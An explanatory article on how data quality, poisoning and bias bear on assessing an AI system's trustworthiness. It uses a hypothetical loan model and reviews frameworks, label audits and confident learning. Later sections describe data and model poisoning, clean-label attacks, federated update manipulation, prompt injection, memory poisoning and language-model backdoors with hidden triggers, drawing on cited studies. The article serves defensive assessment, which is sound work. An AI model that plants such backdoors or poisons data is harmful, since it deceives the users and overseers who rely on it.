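# Data quality, poisoning and bias in assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy

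## What an assessment of trustworthiness examines

An assessment of trustworthiness examines whether people have good reason to rely on an AI system for a particular job, such as scoring loan applicants or reading medical scans. Assessors consider privacy, documentation and human supervision, among other things. They also ask three questions about how the system was built: whether the training data were good enough for the purpose (data quality), whether anyone could have tampered with the data or the model (poisoning), and whether the resulting system treats groups of people differently (bias). Specialists in data management, computer security and fairness developed these topics largely separately, although they all study examples and what a model learns from them.

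### How a model learns from examples

Developers of such systems mostly do not write rules. They give a program a large number of examples and let it find the pattern. For a model that judges loan applications, each example is the record of a past application. It holds some facts about the applicant (income, debts, years in the same job) and a recorded answer, the label, which here is "creditworthy" or "not creditworthy". The model itself is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The training program feeds in a record, compares the model's output with the recorded answer, and shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction would shrink the difference. Then it takes the next record, and it usually goes through the whole file many times. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make this average small:

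$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of records, *x<sub>i</sub>* stands for the facts in record *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the recorded answer for that record, *f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the model's output, and ℓ measures how far that output is from the recorded answer.

The expression shows why faults in the data become faults in the model. The procedure does not check whether the recorded answer *y<sub>i</sub>* is correct, so a typing error, a prejudiced decision from years ago and a forged entry all affect the parameters just as a correct record does. The expression is also an average over records, so a group with few records contributes little to it. A model can do badly on that group and still have a low average error.

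A model that merely memorised its examples would be useless on new applicants. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, a review for practitioners, describe the aim as generalisation: getting from limited training data to accurate predictions about unseen data. They note that a gap usually remains between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Developers therefore divide their examples into three parts. They fit the parameters on the training data. They use the validation data to compare versions of the model, for instance to decide how complex it should be or when training should stop. The test data stay out of use until the end, and accuracy on them, the share of correct answers, is the figure that developers normally report. (Why not report the validation figure? A developer who tries fifty versions and keeps the best scorer has partly picked a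 lucky one, so its validation score flatters it.)

This routine is good at catching memorising but poor at catching bad data, because the test records usually come from the same source as the training records. If the source contains few people from some group, the test does too. If past loan officers were prejudiced, a prediction that reproduces their prejudice counts as correct. And if an attacker has made the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a secret signal, accuracy stays high because an ordinary test contains no such inputs.

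Engineers have measured some of these effects in industrial systems. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI in equipment such as vehicles and factory machinery. In one study, a simulation of hydraulic monitoring, sensor readings slowly drifted from the true values while a shared model was trained over repeated rounds. The model's recall, the share of cases needing a flag that it caught, fell from 91.1 to 78.3 per cent. Removing the influence of the bad contributions reversed much of the drop.

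The review also describes a worse possibility, in which faulty data are there from the start and become part of the baseline. A monitor that compares new data with that baseline then finds nothing unusual. Gopinath and colleagues say that the studies suggest this when read together, but none of the 27 followed data through a system's whole life, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the drifting sensors.

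### Trust and trustworthiness

An assessment has to distinguish trust from trustworthiness, although everyday speech often treats them as the same. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trust as a person's willingness to rely on AI in a situation that involves risk and uncertainty. Trustworthiness is the property of the system that justifies such reliance. People can therefore trust an untrustworthy system or refuse to trust a trustworthy one. They may also rely on a system they distrust. A bank clerk, for example, may distrust a scoring model but follow it because the bank's procedure requires it. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats reliance as behaviour and measures it separately from attitude.

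Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports broad agreement that people rely on artefacts as much as they rely on each other, but no such agreement about trust. An assessor can leave that dispute open, because the assessment concerns whether people have good grounds for relying on the system, and both sides accept that people rely on machines.

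An assessment of trustworthiness must specify who is relying on the system and what they are relying on it to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) define trust in an AI model as the belief that it will keep to a particular commitment, which they call a contract. They insist that any discussion of trust must make the contract explicit. Trust also requires risk, since a person with nothing to lose has no need of it. In credit scoring, one of their examples, the loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks a refusal or a higher interest rate than he or she deserves. A model could therefore keep the officer's contract by limiting defaults but break the applicants' contract by wrongly rejecting a whole group of people, so whether it is trustworthy would depend on which contract is being assessed.

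Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a system warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, an officer who trusts a model because its screens look professional has unwarranted trust, even if the model is good.

They also show why overall accuracy makes a poor contract. Imagine two models that are each right half the time on a yes-or-no question. One errs at random. The other errs mostly on certain kinds of people, and its user knows which kinds. The averages are identical, yet only the patterned model lets its user anticipate when an answer will be correct. (It is also, of course, the one more likely to discriminate.)

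Users seldom observe trustworthiness directly. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) summarises a model by Schlicker and colleagues in which the system gives off cues, such as a published accuracy figure, that the user has to notice and interpret. An assessment is a way to give users better cues. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) presents a scoring scheme designed to help users match their trust to the system. However, *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness, concludes that researchers still do not know how to evaluate actual trustworthiness in practice with concrete measures, or how to bring users' perceptions into line with it.

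### Assessments, audits and certificates

Anyone can assess a system, including the company that built it, but an audit must be independent. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, defines an audit as an independent examination of some required properties of a company, product or piece of software, which gives outsiders assurance about it. Governments use "assurance" as the broader term. The Australian Department of Industry's *Terms and definitions* describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems.

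A certificate is a formal statement issued at the end of an assessment. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use the general term "attestation" for issuing a statement that a product or organisation has demonstrably fulfilled specified requirements. According to the notes to their definition, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* page reproduces, a supplier's statement about itself is a "declaration", while "certification" refers to statements by an outside body. The notes also specify that the statement conveys assurance but is not by itself a legal guarantee.

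What a certificate means also depends on what was assessed. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a European technical report in the iTeh Standards catalogue, lists systems, data, designs, claims, organisations and persons as possible subjects of assessment. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) covers only the management system through which an organisation governs its AI work. A lender could hold that certificate even if no outsider had ever tested its loan model for planted records or compared the model's error rates between groups. The certificate would be evidence that the lender has procedures, but it would not be a finding about the model.

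### The seven European requirements

In Europe, the expression "trustworthy AI" owes much of its currency to the High-Level Expert Group, which the Commission created in June 2018. The group published a draft of its guidelines that December and received more than 500 comments. The final version came out on 8 April 2019. As the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page explains, the guidelines ask that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, and they break this down into seven requirements:

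1. Human agency and oversight: people can still make their own decisions and supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attacks, works accurately and has a fallback when something fails.
3. Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data, keeps the data sound and controls who has access to them.
4. Transparency: people can trace and understand the system's decisions, and they know that they are dealing with a machine.
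5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system does not put groups at an unfair disadvantage, and people with disabilities can use it.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers weigh what the system does to society and to the natural world.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the results, assessors can examine the system, and those whom it harms can obtain redress.

The guidelines were advisory, unlike the EU's later AI Act, which is law. They included a trial list of questions for checking each requirement. According to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), more than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot. The group presented the final list on 17 July 2020. Developers use it to assess their own systems. The group states that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list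 meets the seven requirements, so the result is a self-assessment, not an audit or a certificate.

The three concerns about training fall under different requirements in the list. Requirement 2 covers security against tampering and includes a question about whether developers considered data poisoning as a possible entry point for attackers. Requirement 3 covers the quality and integrity of data. Requirement 5 covers non-discrimination and includes questions about whether the data reflect the diversity of the people the system affects.

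The guidelines put data quality under requirement 3, but in the final list nearly all the questions under that requirement concern personal data: consent, access rights and data protection officers. The question whether the training data are up to date, of high quality, complete and representative is under requirement 2, in a part on accuracy, and a question about the quality of input data is under requirement 4. Representativeness appears as a condition of accuracy and again as a condition of fairness, with no cross-reference between the two.

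Filing the questions separately can cause problems because the answers all depend on the same training data. The expert group recommends that a team with mixed expertise complete the list, and such a team might naturally assign each requirement to the member who knows it best. If a security engineer then deletes suspicious records, this changes the data on which a colleague has just measured representativeness. Li and colleagues argue that improving each aspect of trustworthiness separately does not guarantee a more trustworthy system, while a failure in any one aspect can undermine the whole. Under requirement 7, the expert group warns that the requirements can conflict and asks developers to document the trade-offs they make, but it does not tell them how to find the conflicts.

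Few practitioners may be in a position to notice a data problem. In *Trustworthy AI in practice*, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) questioned 34 people who work on AI products, using the expert group's definitions. Seventeen had met security issues in their projects and thirteen had met fairness issues. The researchers asked about four principles, and data quality was not one of them. The sample is small and grew out of the researchers' own contacts, so the proportions are weak evidence. The researchers also suspect that some practitioners had fairness problems without recognising them.

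### An invented loan model

A hypothetical lender trains a model to sort loan applications into creditworthy and not creditworthy. It uses 10,000 past applications for training and keeps others back for validation and testing. Of the 10,000 training records, 8,900 come from people in group A and 1,000 from people in group B. These could be any two groups that the lender may not treat differently without good reason, such as people born in the country and people born abroad. An attacker has planted the remaining 100 records. They look like ordinary applications in the lender's database, so the lender believes all 10,000 are genuine.

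An assessor who comes to examine the model starts out knowing no more than the lender does, and asks three questions:

1. **Were the data good enough for the purpose?** The purpose is to judge the people who will apply from now on, so the assessor wants to know how many recorded answers are wrong, what is missing, and whether 1,000 records are enough to learn about group B.
2. **Could anyone have tampered with the data or the model?** This leads to the origin of the records, the list of people who could add to the file or change it, and any part of the model that the lender obtained from elsewhere. The wording is "could have" because a competent attacker leaves little to see.
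3. **Does the model treat group A and group B differently?** Here the assessor turns to the finished model and compares its decisions, and its mistakes, for the two groups.

Suppose the assessor finds an applicant from group B with a steady income and no debts who is recorded as "not creditworthy". A clerk may have ticked the wrong box, a loan officer may have been prejudiced, or the record may be one of the 100. The entry looks the same in all three cases. If the lender deletes it to be safe and it was genuine, the model loses one of only 1,000 examples from that group.

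## Data quality as fitness for a purpose

Whether data are good enough depends on what they are for. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, defined data quality as data that are "fit for use by data consumers", and much later work starts from this definition. Firms at the time mostly tried to improve their data by looking for errors. Wang and Strong suspected that the people who used the data cared about more than accuracy, so they asked them what mattered.

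They first collected 179 attributes of good data from 137 people with experience of using data at work. They then posted a questionnaire to 1,500 business-school graduates, and 355 usable replies came back, with ratings of how much each of 118 attributes mattered. A statistical grouping of the ratings gave twenty dimensions, meaning separate aspects of quality. Finally, thirty people sorted the dimensions on cards, which left fifteen in four categories:

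- **Intrinsic quality:** accuracy, objectivity, believability and reputation.
- **Contextual quality:** relevance, timeliness, completeness, a suitable amount of data, and the value the data add.
- **Representational quality:** the data are easy to interpret and understand, and their format is concise and consistent.
- **Accessibility:** people who need the data can get them, and others cannot.

Accuracy got the best ratings of all, but it was not enough. Managers at one investment firm believed their data were perfect because the data were accurate. The firm's data users disagreed, because some figures reached them too late and others did not show the currency or whether an amount was in thousands or millions.

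Completeness also changed category in the card sorting. Wang and Strong had expected it to belong with accuracy, but in the first round twelve of the eighteen sorters put it with relevance and only four with accuracy. This makes sense because whether a record is complete depends on what the task needs.

The same dataset can therefore be good for one use and bad for another without a single value changing. The hypothetical lender's 10,000 records may be fine for counting how many applications the bank approved last year, yet poor for judging next year's applicants. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, give the example of cholesterol measurements from twenty years ago, which are no basis for predicting a patient's current risk of heart disease. (A historian of diet might want exactly those.)

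Such mismatches often arise when data is reused. *A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* points out that hospitals record diagnoses to treat patients and to claim payment. AI developers then train on these records.

### The METRIC framework

Schwabe and colleagues, most of them at Germany's national metrology institute, wanted a list of the properties a developer should check before training a medical model. They searched three databases in April 2024 and followed up the references of the promising papers. They found 5,408 studies and kept 120. They then extracted 461 different terms for aspects of data quality, many with conflicting definitions or none, and merged them into fifteen dimensions in five groups.

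The framework lists what to look at but leaves developers to choose how to measure it and decide whether the result is adequate for the task. Schwabe and colleagues estimated that about half of the 15 dimensions can be measured mostly by counting, a fifth need mostly human inspection, and the rest need both. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) later split the framework into 26 narrower dimensions, classed 14 as mostly countable, and collected 60 metrics for those 14.

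| Group | A failure in medical data | Mostly countable | Needs at least some judgement (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | Two radiologists outline the same tumour differently | Accuracy, noisy labels, completeness | Credibility of the source, traceability, data poisoning |
| Timeliness | Medical knowledge has moved on, but the recorded diagnosis has not | Currency | Whether the age of the data suits the task |
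| Representativeness | The model will serve all ages, but the data contain nobody under 30 | Class balance, level of detail, dataset size, variety | Coverage within subgroups |
| Informativeness | A doctor's note is too ambiguous to yield a diagnosis | Usefulness of each feature, meaningful gaps, duplicates | Understandability, relevance to the task |
| Consistency | A patient is 5 years old and 180 cm tall | Uniform format, similarity between subsets, drift over time | Plausibility, absence of contradictions |

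Traceability and data poisoning, the two dimensions that bear most directly on tampering, are not among the fourteen that can be quantified. Schwabe and colleagues also treat security, including the question of who can edit the data, as a precondition and leave it out of the framework. A lender could therefore compute all 60 metrics without learning that 100 of its records were planted.

Even the dimensions of data quality that can be counted need interpretation. Becker and colleagues tried their metrics on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 heart recordings. One of them, the Hill number, expresses variety as an effective number of equally large groups. For sex, it was 2.00 in the full collection, the value for two groups of equal size. In a subset they built with 4,000 men and 1,000 women, it fell to 1/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47. For a loan file in which one applicant in ten belongs to group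 B, the same formula gives about 1.2. The lender can confirm the imbalance from this figure, but not whether 1,000 records are enough to learn about group B.

In the trial, the patients' recorded ages also spanned 298 years, because the data providers had entered 300 for everyone over 99 to protect their privacy. Only 37 per cent of the background information was present, but Becker and colleagues did not consider this necessarily bad, since the list of 26 fields was long and varied. They set no pass marks for any metric and doubt that fixed ones could apply across different uses.

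Data that scores higher on a quality measure can be worse for the task. Schwabe and colleagues note that a model trained on very clean measurements may do badly in a clinic where the measurements are noisy. Developers may also include a higher proportion of rare disease cases than the population has, so that the model has enough examples to learn from. This makes the data less representative of the population but better for this purpose.

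Others besides its authors have made some use of the framework. *An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data* (2025) describes how a children's hospital system implemented four METRIC-based checks, including one for whether missing data followed a pattern by hospital site. The team concluded that some of the framework's assessments cannot be run as systematic checks.

### Quality and trustworthiness of data

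Suppose two lenders have identical files of loan records. One has a log of where each record came from and who has changed it. The other bought its file from a broker that has since closed. The two files are equal in quality because their values are the same, but only the first lender can show why it relies on its file.

In their review of industrial systems, Gopinath and colleagues call what the second lender lacks "data trustworthiness". They consider data trustworthy to the degree that checkable evidence supports using the data for a particular AI task or decision, which depends on context and time. Data quality concerns the properties of the data, while data trustworthiness concerns the evidence someone can produce about them.

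The review sorts sixteen concerns into two views. Five are about the source of the data, such as its provenance, tampering and the condition of sensors. The other eleven are about the content, such as missing values, wrong labels and poor coverage. Evidence about the source cannot replace evidence about the content, because a perfect record of where a number came from does not prove that the number is right. For example, the first lender's log might accurately record a clerk's mistake.

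Some engineers combine quality measurements into a single trust score. In one experiment that the review describes, researchers injected noise into sensor data, and the score fell as prediction errors rose, with a correlation of −0.95. The correlation is strong, but the score was itself made up of quality measures. Gopinath and colleagues accept the result only as evidence that the score tracked model error in that experiment.

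For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) also interviewed sixteen practitioners in nine organisations between April and June 2026. The interviewees judged data by whether the data could support a particular claim about an AI system, which is a narrower test than fitness for a general use. Data that are good enough to train a model may be too weak to support the claim that it is safe. Many interviewees also wanted to trace a system's decisions back through the model to the data, and one said that "any data without lineage is not trustable". (Wang and Strong had dropped traceability from their list in 1996, partly because their respondents did not rank it highly.) In practice, tracing often failed between teams, because each team could explain its own stage but nobody was responsible for the whole process.

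One interviewee, who worked with data from vehicle fleets, said that the most severe crashes destroy the equipment that records them. Their team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack data on the worst tenth, which by the interviewee's figures accounts for 95 per cent of fatal accidents. Checking individual records would not reveal this gap. A lender's data has a similar gap, because the lender does not learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

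The researchers recruited the sixteen interviewees through professional contacts, and nine of them worked on vehicles and other safety-critical systems. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these problems occur, but they don't reliably indicate how often.

### Auditing a random sample of labels

When a model learns from recorded answers, or labels, wrong labels are an obvious thing to look for, and the simplest way to estimate their number is to check some by hand. Suppose the assessor draws 400 of the lender's 10,000 records at random, and an experienced loan officer checks each original application to work out what the label should have been. The officer finds that 12 of the 400 labels, or 3 per cent, are wrong.

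Another sample of 400 would probably have given a slightly different number, so the assessor reports a range as well. A common choice is the Wilson interval. For an observed error rate *p̂* in a sample of *n* records it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* = 1.96 gives 95 per cent confidence, meaning that about 95 in 100 intervals built in this way from repeated samples would contain the true rate. With 12 errors in 400 records the interval runs from about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent. In the whole file, that would be somewhere between 170 and 520 wrong labels. A lender might well accept this.

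Now the assessor splits the sample by group:

| | Records checked | Wrong labels | Error rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 360 | 9 | 2.5% | 1.3% to 4.7% |
| Group B | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 2.6% to 20% |
| All | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 1.7% to 5.2% |

For group B the interval is so wide that it says little. The true rate might be close to the overall figure, or one label in five might be wrong. (The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts the same margin around 7.5 per cent, would put the lower end below zero. This is one reason to prefer Wilson's for small samples.)

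The audit does not establish whether group B's labels are worse. If the errors had nothing to do with group, three or more of the twelve would still fall in group B by chance about one time in nine. An assessor who reports only the 3 per cent hides this uncertainty. Dong, Sahri and Palpanas (2024), in their survey *Data Quality Awareness*, warn that overall figures can mislead in the same way for missing values, since a dataset may be 50 per cent complete overall but only 25 per cent complete in the one field that matters.

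Sampling group B separately would solve this. If the officer checked 400 of the group's 1,000 records and again found 7.5 per cent wrong, the interval would shrink to roughly 5.3 to 10.5 per cent. The lender would then have good reason to think that group B's error rate was above the overall 3 per cent.

### Agreement between annotators

The audit took for granted that the officer's second opinion was right. One way to test this is to have two annotators, the people who assign labels, judge the same records independently. The raw share of matching answers is misleading, however, because two people who say "creditworthy" most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

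$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of matching answers, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected if each annotator answered at random but kept their own proportions of yes and no. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Two officers might judge the same 100 applications, both approving 75, both rejecting 15, and splitting on the other ten, with each approving five that the other rejects. They agree on 90 per cent. Each approved 80 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If they had instead both approved the same 90, rejected none in common, and split on the other ten in the same way, they would still agree on 90 per cent. But each would have approved 95 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance would be 0.905 and kappa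 would be about −0.05.

Kappa needs at least two labels per record, which many datasets do not have. Becker and colleagues had to leave the dimension "noisy labels" blank for the heart recordings because most had a label from only one annotator. Kappa also measures only agreement, so two officers who share a prejudice can have a kappa of 1 even when their labels are wrong.

A low kappa is also ambiguous, because some questions have no single right answer. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on how people label data for AI. They argue that the field habitually treats disagreement as measurement error and removes it by majority vote, even though it often carries information. In one study they cite, annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. In another, women and men judged the safety of the same streets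 differently. A majority vote would discard the smaller group's answer, although neither group had made a mistake. Munir and colleagues also describe annotators who give the answer they think the client wants because dissent could cost them pay, so high agreement can be partly an artefact of this pressure.

Schwabe and colleagues give an example of a noisy label in which two radiologists outline the same structure differently "due to different opinions or shaky hands". The example groups two causes that are easily confused. A steadier hand would prevent the differences caused by shaking, but the radiologists could still disagree about where the outline belongs.

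Some labels record facts, while others depend partly on judgement. Whether a borrower repaid is a fact, so a record that has it wrong contains an error. Whether an applicant was "creditworthy" when they applied is partly a judgement, and two careful loan officers might disagree about someone with a good income and a short work history. The lender can keep both officers' answers in such cases and count the disagreements separately from errors. If there are many disagreements, the lender probably needs to refine its definition of "creditworthy" before revising the labels.

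### Confident learning

Checking all 10,000 records by hand would be expensive, and many datasets are far larger. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presents a method that uses a model to look for label errors. It works with any model that outputs a probability for each possible label.

1. **Predict each label from the other records.** The developer divides the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three and has it predict the fourth, then rotates until every record has a prediction. No record helps to train the model that judges it.
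2. **Set a threshold for each class.** A class is one of the possible labels. Its threshold is the average probability that the model gives to class *j* across the records that carry the label *j*:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j;x)$$

   where *X<sub>j</sub>* is the set of those records and *p̂(j; x)* is the predicted probability that record *x* has label *j*.

3. **Count the confident contradictions.** If a record carries the label *i* but its probability for another class *j* reaches *t<sub>j</sub>*, the method counts it as an *i* that should be a *j*. If several classes reach their thresholds, the one with the highest probability wins. If none does, the record stays out of the count.
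4. **Scale the counts up.** Suppose 500 records carry a certain label, and the method counts 360 as correct, 40 as wrong and 100 as neither. Forty of the 400 counted records is 10 per cent, so it estimates 50 errors among the 500.
5. **Remove the suspects and train again.** The developer gives extra weight to the remaining records of classes that lost many.

The applicant from group B has a steady income, no debts and the label "not creditworthy". If the thresholds are 0.85 for "creditworthy" and 0.60 for "not creditworthy", the method flags this label when the model gives the applicant a 0.90 probability of being creditworthy. It does not flag the label at 0.75, although the model still gives the label a higher probability of being wrong than right. The method uses a separate threshold for each class because models are often more confident about some classes than others. Always trusting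 the more probable class would flag too many records as belonging to the class the model is overconfident about.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method flags every wrong label and no correct ones if the predicted probabilities are close enough to the truth and some further conditions hold. They also tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after deliberately switching some of the labels. Models trained on the cleaned data outperformed those produced by seven competing approaches. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, they used the method to estimate that 645 pictures of missiles carried the broader label "projectile".

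The method does not always flag the same errors that people recognise. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared its results on CIFAR-10 with errors that humans recognised and found that the two did not match well. It is therefore best to have a person check flagged records before deleting them. Deleting them unchecked can also affect a small group more than a large one.

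The proof makes two assumptions that matter for the lender. The first is that every record has a single true label, which Munir and colleagues would dispute for many tasks. The second is that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. Creditworthy applicants from groups A and B would therefore have to be equally likely to be wrongly labelled "not creditworthy", which would not be the case if the loan officers were prejudiced against one group.

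They would also mislead the model that does the checking. If past officers wrongly rejected most good applicants from group B, a model trained on their decisions learns to predict rejection for that group, so it gives the wrong labels a high probability and the method passes them as correct. An engineer in the interview study by Gopinath and colleagues used a similar check on annotations for self-driving cars, sending back those that the model fitted unusually badly. The check found errors on a scale that no human review could match, but the researchers point out that such a model inherits the blind spots of the annotations it learned from. The lender's check is likewise most likely to miss wrong labels that follow a consistent pattern. A random audit of group B can still catch them, provided the officer rechecking the files does not share the prejudice.

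## What counts as data poisoning and model poisoning

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to change what a model learns. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying records. The lender's 100 planted records fit this description whether the attacker invented them or edited real applications. A prejudiced loan officer's decisions are not poisoning, even if they do more harm, because the officer was not trying to influence a model.

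### Three meanings of "model poisoning"

The term "model poisoning" is less settled. The EU's AI Act uses it narrowly, for attacks on "pre-trained components used in training", and uses "data poisoning" for attacks on the training data set. The Act's text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, asks for measures against both. A pre-trained component is a model, or part of one, that has already been trained, often at another company. The lender might buy a language model that turns the free text of an application into numbers, and then train its loan model on those numbers. If someone had altered the language model, the loan model could be faulty too, even if nothing was wrong with the applications.

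Security researchers often use "model poisoning" to mean an attack on federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their records. Each participant trains on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates, commonly by averaging them. A malicious participant can send a false update. If nine banks propose raising a parameter by 0.02 and a tenth proposes lowering it by 0.5, the plain average lowers it by 0.032, so one bank's update outweighs the other nine. NIST's definition covers this situation as well as the previous one, since in both the attacker controls the model or its parameters directly.

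Some writers use "model poisoning" for any attack during training, including planting records in the training data. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft European cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 of May 2026, moves partway towards this usage. Its scope repeats the Act's wording, but its definition of the term also covers model parameters, architectures and training processes. A note to the definition still distinguishes tampering with the model from tampering with its data.

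These differences matter when an assessor reads a supplier's paperwork, because "we tested for model poisoning" might mean that the supplier checked a downloaded component, screened updates from partners or searched for planted records. It is clearer to reserve "data poisoning" for tampering with records and "model poisoning" for tampering with the model or its updates. Even then, one event can be both. An attacker who plants records in the language-model supplier's data poisons that data, and the lender then receives a tampered component and probably cannot inspect the records behind it.

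### Attacks on a finished model

Poisoning changes a model's parameters, while other attacks leave them unchanged and manipulate the finished model's inputs. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. If an applicant discovers that listing one debt as two turns a refusal into an approval, they have exploited a weakness in the model but have not poisoned it. The AI Act lists these attacks separately from poisoning.

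Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. Some models keep notes between tasks, and an attacker can tamper with those too. People call this "memory poisoning", which can be confused with model poisoning. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from behaviour trained into the model's weights (parameters). Deleting a false note removes its effect, but behaviour in the weights remains. An input filter cannot stop that behaviour unless the trigger is known.

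The draft standard also blurs this distinction. Its definition of data poisoning includes data that a system retrieves while it is running. A doctored page in a chatbot's reference library would therefore count as data poisoning under the standard but not under the Act, which refers to the training data set.

### What the attacker can change

Some attackers can change only the labels. For example, a clerk with access to one column of the lender's database could change "creditworthy" to "not creditworthy". Others can add records but cannot control the labels, and NIST calls their attacks "clean-label" poisoning. Someone who files invented loan applications is in this position, because a loan officer assigns the label.

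Clean-label attacks are hard to detect with the audit of 400 randomly chosen records. On average, the sample would contain four of the 100 planted records. The officer who rechecks them will pass all four if their labels are correct given the facts on the form, and any wrong labels will look like clerks' mistakes.

An attacker who controls the weights can tamper with a model without access to the lender's records. In the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, the attacker published the model after training hidden behaviour into it. The tampered models were about as accurate on ordinary tasks as a harmless version. NIST also lists attackers who can change the training code, including third-party software libraries. An assessor checking for tampering therefore needs to know more than who can edit the loan file.

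### What the attacker wants

Attackers with the same access may have quite different aims, and some aims are much easier to notice than others:

| Aim | The loan model after a successful attack | What an ordinary accuracy test shows |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | Makes more mistakes on all kinds of applicants | A fall in accuracy |
| Chosen cases | Approves one particular applicant who should be refused | Almost nothing |
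| One group | Wrongly refuses more applicants from group B | A small fall if the group is small |
| Backdoor | Approves any application that contains a chosen signal | Nothing, unless a test case contains the signal |

If one in ten test applicants belongs to group B, an attack that lowers accuracy for that group by 20 percentage points lowers overall accuracy by only two. The lender could easily attribute that drop to chance or a change in the market.

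A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Researchers measure it by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts backdoors, which preserve accuracy on clean inputs, with label flipping, which lowers overall performance.

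NIST wrote in 2025 that backdoors were the only attacks in the literature that required control of both the training data and the test data, since the attacker also had to put the trigger into an input. Later experiments weaken that requirement, because an innocent user can set off the backdoor without the attacker doing anything further. Pallakonda and colleagues used the calendar year as the trigger, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary text that could turn up on the target's own computer.

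### How much poison an attack needs

For general damage, the poisoned share of the data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched language models that differed only in the share *ε* of poisoned text. They then compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on clean material:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\;\approx\; C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

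Here *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Simple theory predicts *a* = 2, because training on clean data ends near the parameters that give the lowest error. A little poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to *ε*, and near that minimum the error rises with the square of the distance. Diluting the poison tenfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold. In the experiments, the damage did shrink as the poisoned share fell, but *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare, extreme examples in the data could explain this.

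Backdoors seem to follow a different rule. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

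They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models saw more clean text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text for each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

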